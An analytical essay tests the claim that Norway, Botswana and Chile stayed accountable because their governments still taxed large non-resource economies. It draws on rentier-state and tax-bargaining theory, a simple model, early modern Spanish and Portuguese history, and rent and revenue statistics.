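# Whether countries escaped the resource curse because they still taxed a large non-resource economy

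## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

The political resource curse is the claim that reliance on revenue from natural resources, especially oil, makes governments less democratic and less accountable. The economic geographer Richard Auty first used the phrase "resource curse" in print in 1993. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) reviewed hundreds of studies of its political side and found strong evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments stay in power.

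Accounts of the resource curse usually list exceptions. In *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?*, the economist Ragnar Torvik writes that "for every Nigeria or Venezuela there is a Norway or a Botswana". The OECD's *To Benefit from Plenty* pairs Norway with Chile. In *Governance Strategies to Remedy the Natural Resources Curse*, Siegle (2019) classified resource-rich countries by their type of government in 2007, with 24 of the oil and gas producers as autocracies and Norway, Botswana and Chile as democracies.

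Norway discovered North Sea oil in 1969 and used state institutions to bring the wealth under political control (Listhaug 2005, *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway*). Botswana grew out of poverty by mining diamonds under a single governing party. That party lost the 2024 election after almost six decades in power and helped its successors take over (econlife 2024). Chile has vast copper deposits and an elected government, though its armed forces ruled from 1973 to 1990.

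One explanation for these cases is that most people earned their living outside the mines and oilfields, and the state taxed those earnings to fund much of its budget. According to a post on the blog Future Challenges, Norway taxes both its oil and its citizens heavily, whereas some oil states do not tax citizens at all and so have less need of their approval. The claim under test is that this taxed economy is part of the reason the three governments stayed answerable.

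### Rent, rentier states and accountability

A resource rent is what a natural resource sells for minus the full cost of extracting it, including a normal return on capital. If a barrel of oil sells for $70 and costs $25 to produce, including investors' ordinary profit, the rent is $45. Resource revenue is the part of resource income that the state receives through taxes on extraction, royalties, dividends or direct ownership.

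Foreign companies kept much of the developing world's oil rent until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s. Ross finds that states with and without oil were equally likely to become democratic between 1960 and 1979, but that afterwards states without oil were almost three times as likely to do so as states with it. The timing suggests that oil rent has little effect on politics until it becomes government revenue, though much else changed in the world around 1980.

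Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* traces the modern idea of the rentier state from a 1970 essay on Iran by the economist Hossein Mahdavy. Mahdavy observed that a government could grow without taxing anyone if foreigners paid enough money directly to the state. This made the government independent of its citizens and gave it money to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later writers shortened this to "no representation without taxation".

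A rentier state lives mainly on rents, not on taxes paid by its own citizens. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series on AI and economic power, lists both Norway and Saudi Arabia as rentier states, yet puts oil at about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Of the two, only Saudi Arabia meets the definition.

Accountability means citizens' practical ability to question, restrain and replace those who govern them. A country escapes the political curse if its citizens keep that ability after resource money arrives, or later regain it. Economic growth and generous welfare are separate matters. Under Sultan Qaboos, who ruled from 1970 to 2020, Oman cut child mortality from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 by 2010, but Omanis could not vote him out. Eibl and Hertog, in *From Rents to Welfare*, use Oman to argue that oil rulers facing subversive threats hand out welfare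 to co-opt the population. The usual list of exceptions to the curse also needs some care, since much of it comes from writing about economic performance. Torvik's sentence about Norway and Botswana, for example, concerns growth.

The three countries also may not all have had a political curse to escape. Ross reports that petroleum is the only resource that studies consistently link to less democracy, which leaves out copper. The evidence on diamonds is less clear. One study he reviews found that kimberlite diamonds, the kind mined from volcanic rock in Botswana, lengthen autocrats' rule much as oil does, while other minerals can shorten it. The best-supported finding is that oil helps keep autocracies from becoming democratic. Studies disagree about its effect on existing democracies. Some find that it stabilizes them, some find no effect, and a few find that it stabilizes rich democracies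 and damages poor ones. Norway stayed democratic through the oil years, which contradicts only the stronger, less well-supported claim that oil also undermines existing democracies.

### How the indices score it

Most of the numbers come from three datasets. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) combines ratings from country experts into indices. Its electoral democracy index, also known as the polyarchy score, runs from 0 to 1 and covers elected officials, clean elections, suffrage, freedom of association and freedom of expression. Separate V-Dem indices cover the limits that courts and legislatures place on the executive. Freedom House awards up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties, and sorts countries into Free, Partly Free and Not Free. Polity, which ends in 2018, runs from −10 to 10 and rates how leaders gain office, what constrains them and how open political competition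 is. Researchers commonly treat scores of 6 and above as democratic.

None of these scores includes the source of a government's revenue, so a correlation between tax reliance and democracy is not true by construction. For a sense of scale, *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* finds that the average polyarchy score of 36 oil producers is about nine percentage points above trend 15 years after production peaks.

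The scores have limits that matter for Norway and Botswana. Polity has given Norway its top score of 10 since before oil was discovered there, so a modest loss of accountability would not have shown up. José Cheibub, Jennifer Gandhi and James Vreeland, whose yes-or-no classification Ross uses to measure transitions, count a country as democratic only once a governing party has lost an election and left office. They therefore classed Botswana as a dictatorship. The governing party's defeat in 2024 would reverse that classification, so the answer can depend on whether citizens have already used their power to replace a government.

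### Three versions of the claim

"They still taxed a large non-resource economy" runs together three kinds of dependence, and the evidence may favour one without favouring the others.

In the revenue version of the claim, a state that depends on taxes needs people to declare their income and pay, so its rulers have to offer something in return, such as a say over spending. Ross describes this pattern in undemocratic states, where heavier taxes often bring demands for accountability, and non-tax revenue lets a ruler lower taxes and quieten those demands. If this version is right, accountability should weaken as tax reliance (the share of state revenue that comes from non-resource taxes) falls, even where people still earn well.

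The income version would hold even if the tax rate were zero. Newspapers, unions, opposition parties and lawsuits need money from people whose living the government cannot cut off, so what matters is who controls people's pay. A civil servant whose salary comes from oil may pay income tax every month and still have good reason to keep quiet. Shopkeepers are harder to place because no minister can dismiss them, but if their customers are all civil servants, their trade rises and falls with the oil budget. The political scientist Thad Dunning, whose work Ross summarises, raises an objection. He argues that in very unequal countries wealthy elites resist democracy because they fear that voters will seize their assets, and that oil money eases this fear. Private income may therefore fund opposition to democracy as well as opposition to autocrats.

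In the labor version of the claim, people have power over governments because governments need them to run the economy, staff offices and serve in the security forces, and they can strike, resign or refuse orders. Oil weakens this power because, as the historian Frederick Cooper wrote, it "requires little labor, and much of it from foreigners". *AI Risk and the Resource Curse* describes an extreme case in which a ruler hires foreign contractors to extract the oil and uses the proceeds to hire security forces. Even that ruler needs human guards, and most oil states employ large numbers of citizens as clerks, teachers and soldiers. Oil has therefore never completely removed the need for labor, but *The Intelligence Curse* argues that advanced AI could.

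| Version | What rulers depend on | A case that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Taxes paid by citizens | A government that collects little from its citizens, yet obeys its courts and leaves office when it loses |
| Income | Pay and property outside the state's control | The same, where most households live on public wages or transfers |
| Labor | Citizens as workers, officials and soldiers | The same, where foreigners do most of the work and the guarding |

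Since the claim says "partly", no single case of this kind would refute it. Several would.

### The rival explanation

Most writers on Norway instead credit its success to good institutions that existed before oil. The economist Steinar Holden, quoted in *The Intelligence Curse*, says that when Norway discovered oil it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with a capable bureaucracy, little corruption, working courts and an active press. Norad's *Will good governance cure the resource curse?* repeats the oil economist Paul Stevens's quip that anyone hoping to copy Norway would have to start with 4.5 million Norwegians, and adds an educated population and offshore skills to the list of advantages.

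Robinson, Torvik and Verdier (2005) also make the argument in a theoretical model, where a resource boom makes holding office more valuable and gives politicians more to spend on winning elections. In the model, whether the economy gains or loses depends on whether institutions promote accountability. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, compared each of 12 countries that had oil shocks with a weighted mix of countries that had none but had looked similar beforehand. Democracy suffered in the long run in most of the 12, but not where it had been strong to begin with.

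The institutional explanation overlaps with the tax explanation, because a working tax system is one of the institutions that Norway had before oil. Karl's 1997 book on oil states, which a discussion of *The Intelligence Curse* quotes at length, contains both ideas. She holds that the origin of a state's revenue shapes the state, but makes an exception for countries where serious state building came before the export. The explanations differ on what happens later. If institutions sustain themselves once built, a democracy can stop taxing its citizens and remain a democracy. If accountability depends on a continuing need for taxpayers, it should weaken as that need disappears, perhaps so slowly that nobody notices for decades. Norway's experience fits both explanations, since it had the old institutions and kept the taxes. A country with established elections and few taxes on its citizens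 is a much better test.

### What the evidence can and cannot show

Theory can show that a mechanism is coherent and which conditions it needs, but not that it operated in Botswana or Chile. National accounts and budget data come closer because they can rule out the revenue version of the claim for a given country, by showing that taxed work supplied little of its government's revenue. But when the state spends resource rent at home, the money reappears as wages, sales and taxes in the rest of the economy, so a large non-resource sector may partly reflect spending of oil money. Ross adds that government revenue from extraction is among the most important things to measure and among the hardest, since governments understate or conceal it.

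Country histories can show whether taxes came before elections, whether taxpayers ever used their position to win concessions, and what rulers did when resource money arrived. Researchers still have to judge what would have happened without the taxes.

Cross-country statistics cover failures as well as successes, but they bring new problems. Rich countries tend to combine large private sectors, high tax reliance and old institutions, and Ross notes that many of the conditions scholars propose are collinear, meaning that they move together so closely that their effects are hard to separate. Causation may also run from politics to oil. Ross thinks this would tend to hide a resource curse rather than create a false one, because bad government deters exploration and so should make troubled countries look poorer in oil than they are. But Smith and Waldner hold that very few current studies have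 a design that credibly deals with the problem.

Experiments deal with this problem by assigning the condition at random. In a field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia's Blora district, a taxation treatment led people to monitor officials more, and a windfall treatment did not. That is good evidence about villagers and local officials. But the claim concerns the survival of national governments, and no experimenter can assign a country its tax system for thirty years.

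Norway, Botswana and Chile are weaker evidence than they seem, because they were chosen for turning out well, and anything they have in common, from taxes to luck, will look like a cause. International IDEA's *Tackling the Resource Curse* reports that scholars based the case for good institutions partly on Norway and Chile, and warns that problems with the methods used in this literature make it hard to draw inferences. The missing comparison is with countries that lost accountability despite having a large taxed economy, and with countries that kept it despite having hardly any taxed economy.

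The list also depends on when somebody draws it up. In 1980 it would have included Venezuela, which had been an oil-funded democracy for some twenty years. The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl argued that oil wealth was a reason for Venezuela's stability. The list would not have included Chile, which was under a military government. By 2007 Siegle classed Chile as a democracy and Venezuela as a mixed regime.

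## Why taxation is thought to produce accountability

Historians of Europe argued that parliaments gained power because kings needed their subjects' money. Specialists on the Middle East later argued that a ruler who gets his money elsewhere does not need a parliament.

The Middle Eastern argument borrowed its main term, "rentier state." Ross (2001) recounts in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* that economists in the early twentieth century used it for European countries that lived partly on loans to other governments. Mahdavy later applied it to states that receive money from foreigners. Hazem Beblawi added two conditions in *The Rentier State* (1987), which he edited with Giacomo Luciani. The state must receive the rent directly, and only a few people may help generate it, while the majority distribute or spend it. Money that migrant workers send home does not qualify because it goes to households.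 Most crop income does not qualify either, since farming employs many people and private sellers collect the proceeds.

Luciani contrasted production states, which have to tax a domestic economy, with allocation states, which get more than about 40% of their revenue from oil or other foreign sources and mainly spend it. He thought discontented citizens of an allocation state do better by seeking a larger personal share than by joining others to change the rules. People who live on state favours compete with one another for them and lack the common grievance that taxpayers have.

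Auty (2006) applies the argument to growth in *Patterns of Rent-Extraction and Deployment in Developing Countries*, reasoning that a government whose income depends wholly on taxing production has a strong incentive to support it. But a ruler who needs taxpayers to prosper does not necessarily need to consult them. Auty classes South Korea between 1963 and 1987 as a benevolent autocracy, with low rents and careful economic management, and its citizens had little say in government for most of that time. In his tests, which he calls very preliminary, the rule of law strengthened with income in low-rent countries as he expected, but political accountability lagged. The theory therefore also has to explain why rulers who depend on taxes would consult taxpayers.

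### How the bargain works

In tax bargaining, rulers give taxpayers a say in government in return for their cooperation. It starts when a ruler needs more money than he has. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the sociologist Charles Tilly traces this need to war. Armies became too expensive for kings to fund from their own lands, so kings had to turn to the people who held the wealth. Where merchants and cities held it, kings negotiated. In Russia, which had little commercial wealth, rulers relied much more on force, working through landlords who controlled the peasants.

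Taxpayers must also be able to withhold something. *A note on taxation, development, and representative government* (Bates and Lien, 1985) models governments that defer to citizens' policy preferences to make them more willing to pay taxes. Citizens may get better terms the more mobile their assets are. A king can count a landowner's fields every year, but a merchant can hide his silver or ship it abroad, so the king has to offer the merchant better terms. By the same reasoning, oil gives citizens little to bargain with, because an oilfield cannot be moved and in most producing countries citizens do not own it.

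The ruler could still try to take the money by force, but that is expensive. The political scientist Margaret Levi made this cost central to *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), in which rulers take as much revenue as their bargaining power, the cost of collection and their impatience allow. Collection is cheapest when compliance is "quasi-voluntary", meaning that people choose to pay because they expect the ruler to keep his promises and their neighbours to pay as well, while the rest face the threat of punishment. An assembly helps with both expectations because taxpayers can hear there what the money is for and see who else has agreed to pay.

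Finally, taxpayers need a way to hold the ruler to his side of the deal after he has the money. Their main safeguard is that he will have to ask them for money again. An assembly can refuse to renew a tax it granted for three years, but it has little left to withhold once it has granted a tax permanently.

The political scientist Mick Moore applied the argument to today's poorer countries. He separates a state's "earned" income, which officials get by dealing with citizens, from "unearned" income such as oil rent and much foreign aid. Relying on earned income does not guarantee that a state will bargain with its citizens, because a collector with armed men can squeeze poor farmers who have no organisation to negotiate for them. The political scientist John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes as a dissenter, saw this pattern in the Middle East, where harsh taxes provoked revolts, especially in the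 countryside. He found little evidence that taxpayers then demanded an account of how governments used the money.

A successful tax bargain does not give everybody a say. In Bates and Lien's model, the need for revenue lets particular parts of the private sector gain control over policy. In eighteenth-century England, long after Parliament had won its struggle with the crown, less than a quarter of adult men could vote. Tax bargaining might explain why rulers answer to somebody, but the widening of the vote needs another explanation.

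### A ruler's choice in numbers

A small model shows what the argument assumes. A ruler receives a rent R every year. He could raise a further T from taxpayers, but they will pay only if he concedes a say in government, which costs him C in lost freedom of action. Suppose that each extra unit of money is worth less to him than the one before. A simple way to write this is to value a budget at its natural logarithm, so that a 10% increase is worth the same to him whether the budget is large or small. He concedes when

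ln(R + T) − ln(R) > C, which is the same as ln(1 + T/R) > C.

Suppose T is 40 and giving taxpayers a say is as bad for the ruler as a 50% larger budget would be good, so C is ln(1.5), or about 0.405.

| Rent (R) | Budget if he concedes (R + T) | Value of the extra money | Tax reliance if he concedes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 1.099 | 67% | Concedes |
| 40 | 80 | 0.693 | 50% | Concedes |
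| 80 | 120 | 0.405 | 33% | Indifferent |
| 160 | 200 | 0.223 | 20% | Refuses |

When the resource rent rises from 40 to 160, the ruler no longer wants to give taxpayers a say in return for 40 in tax, although they are no poorer and sharing power is no worse for him than before. He changes his mind only because extra money is worth less to him when he already has more. If every unit were worth the same to him, he would want the extra 40 equally at any level of rent.

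A larger taxed economy reverses the effect. With a rent of 160, the ruler concedes once taxes can bring in more than 80. This is a simple version of the explanation for Norway, Botswana and Chile, where rents were large but so was the income that governments could get only from taxpayers. With logarithmic values, the choice depends only on tax reliance, so a ruler with enormous rents could still need the country's citizens.

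Expensive ambitions have a similar effect, because rent frees a ruler from taxpayers only if his spending does not grow with it. Suppose the ruler with a rent of 160 is fighting a war that costs 100. He has 60 left, and another 40 is now worth 0.511 to him, so he concedes.

The calculation changes when a parliament already exists. A ruler who abolishes it regains the 0.405 he gave up by having it and loses the taxes, worth 0.223 when the rent is 160. That leaves him 0.182 better off if he loses nothing else. If he would also lose 0.3 through strikes, mutinies and lost trust, he leaves the parliament alone until the rent passes about 360. If he would lose more than 0.405 this way, no rent is large enough to make abolition worthwhile. So a parliament can survive a windfall that would have prevented its creation, as the institutional explanation of Norway holds, and the two explanations make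 different predictions only at very high rents.

The model simplifies a good deal by assuming one ruler and one united body of taxpayers. It also treats C as fixed, though rulers put much effort into collecting taxes in exchange for a smaller concession.

### Ross's channels from oil to unaccountable rule

Taxation is only one way rents might affect politics. Ross sorted the case studies of oil states into a rentier effect, a repression effect and a modernization effect, which may operate at once.

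The rentier effect covers the ways a government uses its budget to keep the public quiet. It can tax people lightly or not at all so that they demand less accountability, which is tax bargaining in reverse. It can also spend heavily on patronage, as Mexico's ruling party did in the oil boom of the 1970s. And it can prevent the growth of groups that do not depend on it, such as an independent business class or civic associations. Scholars disagree about whether governments do the last of these on purpose. Kiren Chaudhry held that Middle Eastern governments in the 1970s deliberately destroyed independent civil institutions. Ruth First found no consistent policy of that kind in Libya, where state enterprises left private business little room to grow. The motive hardly matters for the income version of the claim, because either way fewer people earn a living outside the government's control.

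Under the repression effect, citizens of an oil state may want democracy as much as anyone, but their government has more money to spend on stopping them. In the Republic of Congo, the government used the surge in oil revenue during the 1990s to build up the army and train a presidential guard. Iran spent much of its oil wealth on the military before 1979 but still had a revolution. *Oil Wealth and Regime Survival in the Developing World, 1960-1999* (2004), a statistical study, found that oil made regimes more durable and that repression did not explain this effect.

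The modernization effect does not work through the government's budget. In Ross's version, taken from the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, economic growth leads to democracy because it educates people and moves them into specialised jobs. They get used to thinking for themselves at work, and their skills give them bargaining power against elites. Oil can make a country rich without changing the work most people do. This is close to the labor version of the claim, except that Inglehart thinks the kind of work also changes what workers want.

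Ross's regressions offer some support for each channel, though he calls it suggestive, not conclusive. States that relied more on personal and corporate taxes were more democratic a year later, but the association faded when he allowed two or three years for the taxes to take effect. Ross infers that people respond to tax rises at once or not at all. That might describe protests against a new tax, but it does not seem to fit the slow growth of a parliament through tax bargaining.

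### Dunning, Morrison and Boucoyannis

Dunning argues in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that oil money can ease the fears of wealthy elites, though he accepts that rents can also support autocracy. Voters can have schools and hospitals paid for by oil instead of taxes on the rich, so the rich have less reason to back a coup. But oil also makes power more valuable to anyone who seizes it.

Resource rent lowers the taxes the rich pay under democracy, but it also increases what they could take in a coup. Suppose, for illustration, that voters want public spending of 60 and the rich pay two thirds of all taxes. Without rent, the rich pay 40 in tax. Each unit of rent that goes into the budget saves them two thirds of a unit, so oil makes a coup less attractive if they expect to keep half of the rent they capture, and more attractive if they expect to keep all of it. Once the rent reaches 60, the rich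 pay no tax, and any further rent only increases what they could take in a coup. Dunning therefore expects the democratic effect to be strongest where private wealth is very unequal and the state does not depend wholly on the resource.

Dunning's argument reverses part of the claim about Norway, Botswana and Chile. He argues that a large private economy matters because its owners have something to lose, and that rents help democracy by reducing what the state demands from them. Lighter taxes on the rich would then protect elections, at least in an unequal country, even though they weaken the bargain that the revenue version relies on.

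The political scientist Kevin Morrison argues in "Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability" (2009) that revenue from outside the tax system stabilises whatever regime receives it. A democracy uses the money to tax the rich less, and a dictatorship uses it to spend more on the poor, so in both cases the government placates the group most likely to overthrow it. If he is right, Norway stayed democratic because it was already a democracy when the oil money arrived, not because its citizens kept paying taxes.

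Morrison's argument is about whether regimes survive, though, and a regime can survive while becoming less accountable. A government with plenty of oil money might keep holding elections for decades while its auditors, courts and legislators lose the means to restrain it between elections. Testing the tax bargaining theory against Morrison's argument therefore requires evidence of how closely citizens can control a government, as well as whether elections continue.

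In *Kings as Judges* (2021), Deborah Boucoyannis challenges the European history on which the theory rests. She argues that parliaments grew where kings were strong enough to compel their most powerful subjects. English kings could make great lords attend Parliament, do justice and pay taxes. Attendance was originally a duty, and people came largely because Parliament was a court where they could present petitions. Where a king could not tax the nobility, the nobles had little reason to come, and the assembly stayed weak. In her account, taxation and representation went together because both depended on the power of the crown.

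Boucoyannis disagrees with Bates and Lien about who should have the strongest assemblies. If bargaining is the cause, as Bates and Lien argue, a ruler should concede most to the people he finds hardest to tax. If Boucoyannis is right, those people escape both the tax and the assembly. Her argument also suggests a different danger from a windfall. A ruler with silver or oil may never build the courts and tax offices that bind powerful people to the state, and without these an assembly has little to control.

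### Castile's Cortes and American silver

Spain and Portugal offer a historical test because each had a working parliament, the Cortes, and received large amounts of precious metal from its colonies. By the sixteenth century, only the representatives of 18 cities had full voting rights in Castile's Cortes, and the king needed its consent for new taxes. Drelichman and Voth (2008), in *Institutions and the Resource Curse in Early Modern Spain*, argue that silver let the crown avoid the natural bargain, in which it would accept limits on its power in exchange for higher taxes.

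In 1519, Charles V wanted money for a voyage to claim the crown of the Holy Roman Empire. The Cortes voted for it, but the cities disowned their representatives and revolted, and officials could not collect the levy. Charles paid for the fleet with gold plundered from the Aztecs. The great silver mines at Potosí and Zacatecas began production in the late 1540s, and the crown took a fifth of what private miners extracted. Colonial revenue, nearly all of it silver, made up about 15% of the crown's income in the third quarter of the 16th century and later 20 to 25%, with a peak of 29% in 1587–89. By comparison, Norway drew 24% of its government revenue from oil and gas in 2000–2003.

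Silver never supplied as much as a third of the Spanish crown's revenue, so the crown still needed taxes, but steady shipments made bankers willing to lend. Genoese financiers gave Philip II large short-term loans without the consent of the Cortes. By 1598 his long-term debts were seven times his annual revenue, while Henry VIII of England never managed to borrow more than twice his annual revenue.

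Philip could therefore start a war first and ask for taxes afterwards. In 1575 he stopped payments to his creditors and asked the Cortes to triple the sales tax. The cities' representatives resisted, partly because they knew he lacked the officials to collect the tax directly, as he threatened. While they argued, unpaid royal troops in the Low Countries sacked the loyal city of Antwerp and the Dutch revolt spread. The Cortes gave way in 1577 and doubled the tax, receiving few concessions and no additional control over spending. In the model's terms, silver had reduced C, though not Philip's desire for taxes, because by the time he asked, refusal meant military disaster.

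The defeat of the Armada in 1588 cost a full year's revenue, and Philip returned to the Cortes for money. This time its members attached conditions to a new set of excise taxes, the *millones*. The Cortes had to renew the taxes every few years, and a commission dominated by the cities supervised them. Formally, this was the tax bargaining that theorists describe, but the commission never managed to stop the crown from diverting the money. The crown began packing the commission with its own men in the 1620s, the royal Council of Finance absorbed it in 1647, and after 1663 the Cortes met only for ceremonies.

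The timing does not fit the revenue version neatly. The Cortes won its best terms in the years when silver income peaked, and it came to an end when silver was running out and the crown was taxing as heavily as it could. Drelichman and Voth reply that habits of rule formed during the boom outlasted it. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any later decline would fit. They also acknowledge that nobody can know what would have happened without Potosí. The crown had begun to work around the Cortes before the silver came, through church levies, royal monopolies and the sale of jurisdictions.

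Castile also weakens the idea that a large taxed economy is enough. Even at the peak of silver income, more than 70% of the crown's income came from other sources, a higher share than in many modern oil states. The crown escaped control because it could choose when to ask for money and because the taxpayers' commission could not police the spending. The case also fits Boucoyannis's argument, since the nobles refused a new excise in 1538 and Charles V stopped summoning them to the Cortes, which left the cities to face the king alone.

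Henriques and Palma (2021), in *Comparative European institutions and the Little Divergence, 1385-1800*, question whether silver did much damage in the sixteenth century. They compared Castile, Portugal and England by how often parliaments met and how often they refused or cut the money rulers requested. They also compared taxes raised outside parliament, debasement of the coinage and interest rates on public debt. They found no evidence that Iberian institutions were worse than England's before the English Civil War of the 1640s. By then Castile had received silver for a century without its institutions falling behind those of England, which had no silver mines.

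This finding does not rule out that silver weakened the Cortes. Tudor England is a low standard of comparison, since Henry VIII confiscated the monasteries and sold their land partly to avoid depending on Parliament, and the Cortes might have grown much stronger without silver from Potosí. But it does rule out the simple account in which an assembly declines soon after treasure arrives.

### Portugal's Cortes and Brazilian gold

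In the sixteenth century, the empire was a minor part of the Portuguese economy, though it mattered to royal revenue for part of the century, and the Cortes was no weaker than the English Parliament on the measures Henriques and Palma use. This contradicts Tilly, who used Portugal as an example of a state that lived on overseas trade and so developed few representative institutions.

Prospectors found gold in Brazil around 1694, and the rush was under way by 1697. The Cortes met in 1697–98 and then not again until after the revolution of 1820. Henriques and Palma find that Portugal's checks on royal power had been weakening gradually since the middle of the seventeenth century, so gold cannot have started the decline. The mines also produced far less in the first two decades of the rush than at their peak towards 1750. Gold better explains why eighteenth-century kings never had to summon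 the Cortes than why it stopped meeting.

How far gold freed Portugal's kings from having to ask an assembly for money depends on how much of it reached the treasury. Private miners and merchants owned most of the gold, and the crown's direct share came mainly from a tax of one fifth, which smugglers evaded on a large scale, especially before 1720. The crown also gained indirectly, through customs duties. Portugal's yearly imports from England rose from £355,000 around 1700 to £1.3 million in the late 1750s, and gold paid for the growing trade deficit. The duties on these goods would look like ordinary trade taxes in the royal accounts, but much of the money behind them came from the mines, and the king could collect them without asking an assembly.

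## How large the rents were

Modern statistics can hide resource money much as Portugal's customs accounts did, and writers often quote one measure as if it were another. Three measures bear on the claim about Norway, Botswana and Chile:

- Rent share = (price − average cost of extraction) × quantity extracted ÷ GDP
- Resource revenue share = resource revenue ÷ total state revenue
- Non-resource tax rate = non-resource taxes ÷ non-resource GDP

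The rent share measures how much of a country's output is resource rent, whoever receives it. The usual estimates come from the World Bank, which estimates a price and an average cost for each commodity and adds up the rents from oil, gas, coal, minerals and timber (Our World in Data, *Total natural resource rents*, 2026).

The resource revenue share is the share of government revenue that comes from natural resources. If the state has no other non-tax income, this share and tax reliance add up to 100%. The main source is the Government Revenue Dataset, which the International Centre for Tax and Development (ICTD) launched in 2014 and the UN research institute UNU-WIDER now hosts. According to ICTD, the November 2025 version covers 196 countries and gives revenue with and without natural resources where possible. Before the dataset existed, most tests of the political curse used the total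 value of the resources a country extracted. In *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy*, Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2014) point out that this value only approximates what the theory concerns, which is the money that reaches the government.

The non-resource tax rate measures how heavily the state taxes the economy outside resource extraction. The dataset gives taxes as a percentage of total GDP, which understates this rate in oil countries. If non-resource taxes come to 20% of GDP and extraction is half the economy, the state is taking 40% of the other half.

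Countries with the same oil can differ widely in tax reliance. Suppose two countries each have a GDP of 100, of which extraction accounts for 30, and each state receives 20 from it. One taxes the remaining 70 at 40%, collects 28 and has a tax reliance of 58%. The other taxes it at 5%, collects 3.5 and has a tax reliance of 15%. The difference comes entirely from tax policy, so high tax reliance may be a result of accountable government as well as a cause of it, since voters who want schools and hospitals may choose to pay taxes for them.

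Measures of resource dependence can differ widely for the same country. Norway's rent share averaged about 10% in 2000–2003, according to World Bank figures copied in IndexMundi's *Norway*, while oil and gas supplied 24% of government revenue. *How Institutions Affect Development in Resource-Based Economies* (Chirkova, 2017) reports that raw materials made up 62% of Norway's exports in 2010, when the rent share was 9%. The paper later mistakenly calls the same 62% a share of GDP, which would make Norway look about as dependent on oil as any country in the world.

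### Nine countries compared

The rent shares below are World Bank estimates. They come from IndexMundi's page for Norway, its *Botswana* page, and its rankings *Oil rents (% of GDP)* and *Natural gas rents (% of GDP)*, except for Guyana's, which comes from the ranking *Oil revenue*, and Chile's, which comes from PaintMaps' *Mineral rents (% of GDP) (World)*. The last column gives Freedom House's rating for 2021, the final year of the World Bank's series.

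| Country | Rent share | Year | What it counts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timor-Leste | 45.2% | 2019 | Oil and gas | Free |
| Kuwait | 42.1% | 2019 | Oil | Partly Free |
| Equatorial Guinea | 29.1% | 2019 | Oil and gas | Not Free |
| Saudi Arabia | 24.2% | 2019 | Oil | Not Free |
| Guyana | 22.1% | 2021 | Oil | Free |
| Chile | 16.2% | 2021 | Minerals, mainly copper | Free |
| Norway | 7.0% | 2019 | All resources | Free |
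| Trinidad and Tobago | 4.6% | 2019 | Gas only; oil was 2.7% in 2021 | Free |
| Botswana | 0.7% | 2019 | Coal, metals and timber, but no diamonds | Free |

The rent share does not separate the free countries from the others. Timor-Leste has the highest share and a Free rating, while Saudi Arabia and Guyana have similar shares but opposite ratings. These nine countries were chosen because they are interesting, so they cannot establish a general rule. Guyana had also been producing oil for only about two years, which is too short for much political damage to appear.

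A single year's figure can also mislead, because much of the change from year to year comes from prices. Norway's rent share was 1.7% in 1998 and 11.9% in 2000, though its politics had hardly changed. It peaked at 12.3% in 2008 and averaged about 5% in the 1980s and 1990s, 10% in the 2000s and 8% in the 2010s. Chile's 16.2% comes from a year of record copper prices, but it is still higher than Norway's share in any year from 1970 to 2019.

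### What the World Bank figures leave out

Botswana's 0.7% can't be used to judge whether the country depends on its resources, because the World Bank counts ten minerals and diamonds are not among them. Botswana's recorded peak of 7.5% in 1976 came mostly from metals. According to the US Geological Survey's page *Botswana*, diamonds made up about 70% of the country's exports in 2024. Botswana's own mineral accounts, supported by WAVES, a World Bank partnership for natural resource accounting, do include diamonds.

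The absence of diamonds from the rent data has misled people. Chirkova found a rent share of only 2.7% for Botswana and took it as an indirect sign of development and of coming depletion. She also found that natural resources made up a smaller share of total wealth in Botswana than in Norway. The World Bank's wealth estimates cover the same ten minerals as the rent data, so the missing diamonds probably explain both results.

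A sector's rent share is also smaller than its share of GDP, which includes the wages it pays and the ordinary profit it earns. In the earlier example, a barrel of oil sold for $70 and cost $25 to produce. If $5 of that cost goes to outside suppliers and the rest to wages, equipment and ordinary profit, the barrel adds $65 to GDP but yields only $45 of rent. Chirkova cites a 2006 study that put mining at 40% of Botswana's GDP from the early 1980s to the early 2000s, but the World Bank's rent share for the country never rose above 7.3% in those years.

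Some rent never reaches the treasury. Foreign and private companies may keep it, or the state may forgo it by selling fuel cheaply, as Venezuela did with petrol. The World Bank values oil at world or regional prices, so its rent estimates include this forgone revenue.

International tax figures have a similar fault, because they do not systematically separate taxes on extraction from other taxes (Our World in Data, 2026). Two states could each take 80% of an oil company's profit, one by taxing the company and the other by owning it, and only the state that taxed it would seem to depend on taxpayers. Prichard and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving resource taxes out of tax revenue. They have to group fees, fines and other non-tax income with oil money, but they argue that this makes a political curse harder to detect.

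The boundary of the non-resource economy is uncertain, because Norway's mainland economy includes some large resource rents of its own, mostly from water and fish. Statistics Norway's *The resource rent in the natural resource-based industries in the period 1984-2021* (2022) estimates rent in power generation, fishing and fish farming as well as in oil and gas. Excluding agriculture, it finds that the average yearly rent was almost 260 billion kroner higher in the last five years of the period than in the first five, at 2021 prices. More than 60 billion of the increase came from outside oil and gas.

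### The denominator problem

Dividing rents by GDP makes poor countries look more dependent on their resources than rich ones with the same rent per person. Suppose two countries each earn $1,000 of rent per person. If the rest of the economy produces $1,000 per person, the rent share is 50%. If it produces $49,000, the rent share is 2%. Norway's GDP per person was about three times Saudi Arabia's in 2019, so their rent shares of 7% and 24% represent fairly similar amounts per person.

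A high rent share may reflect a weak non-resource economy more than a lot of oil. Bad government could therefore be mistaken for a resource curse, since a ruler who drives out merchants and manufacturers raises his country's rent share even if it produces no more oil. But Ross argues that bad government also deters exploration, which would lower the rent share, and it is hard to know which effect is larger.

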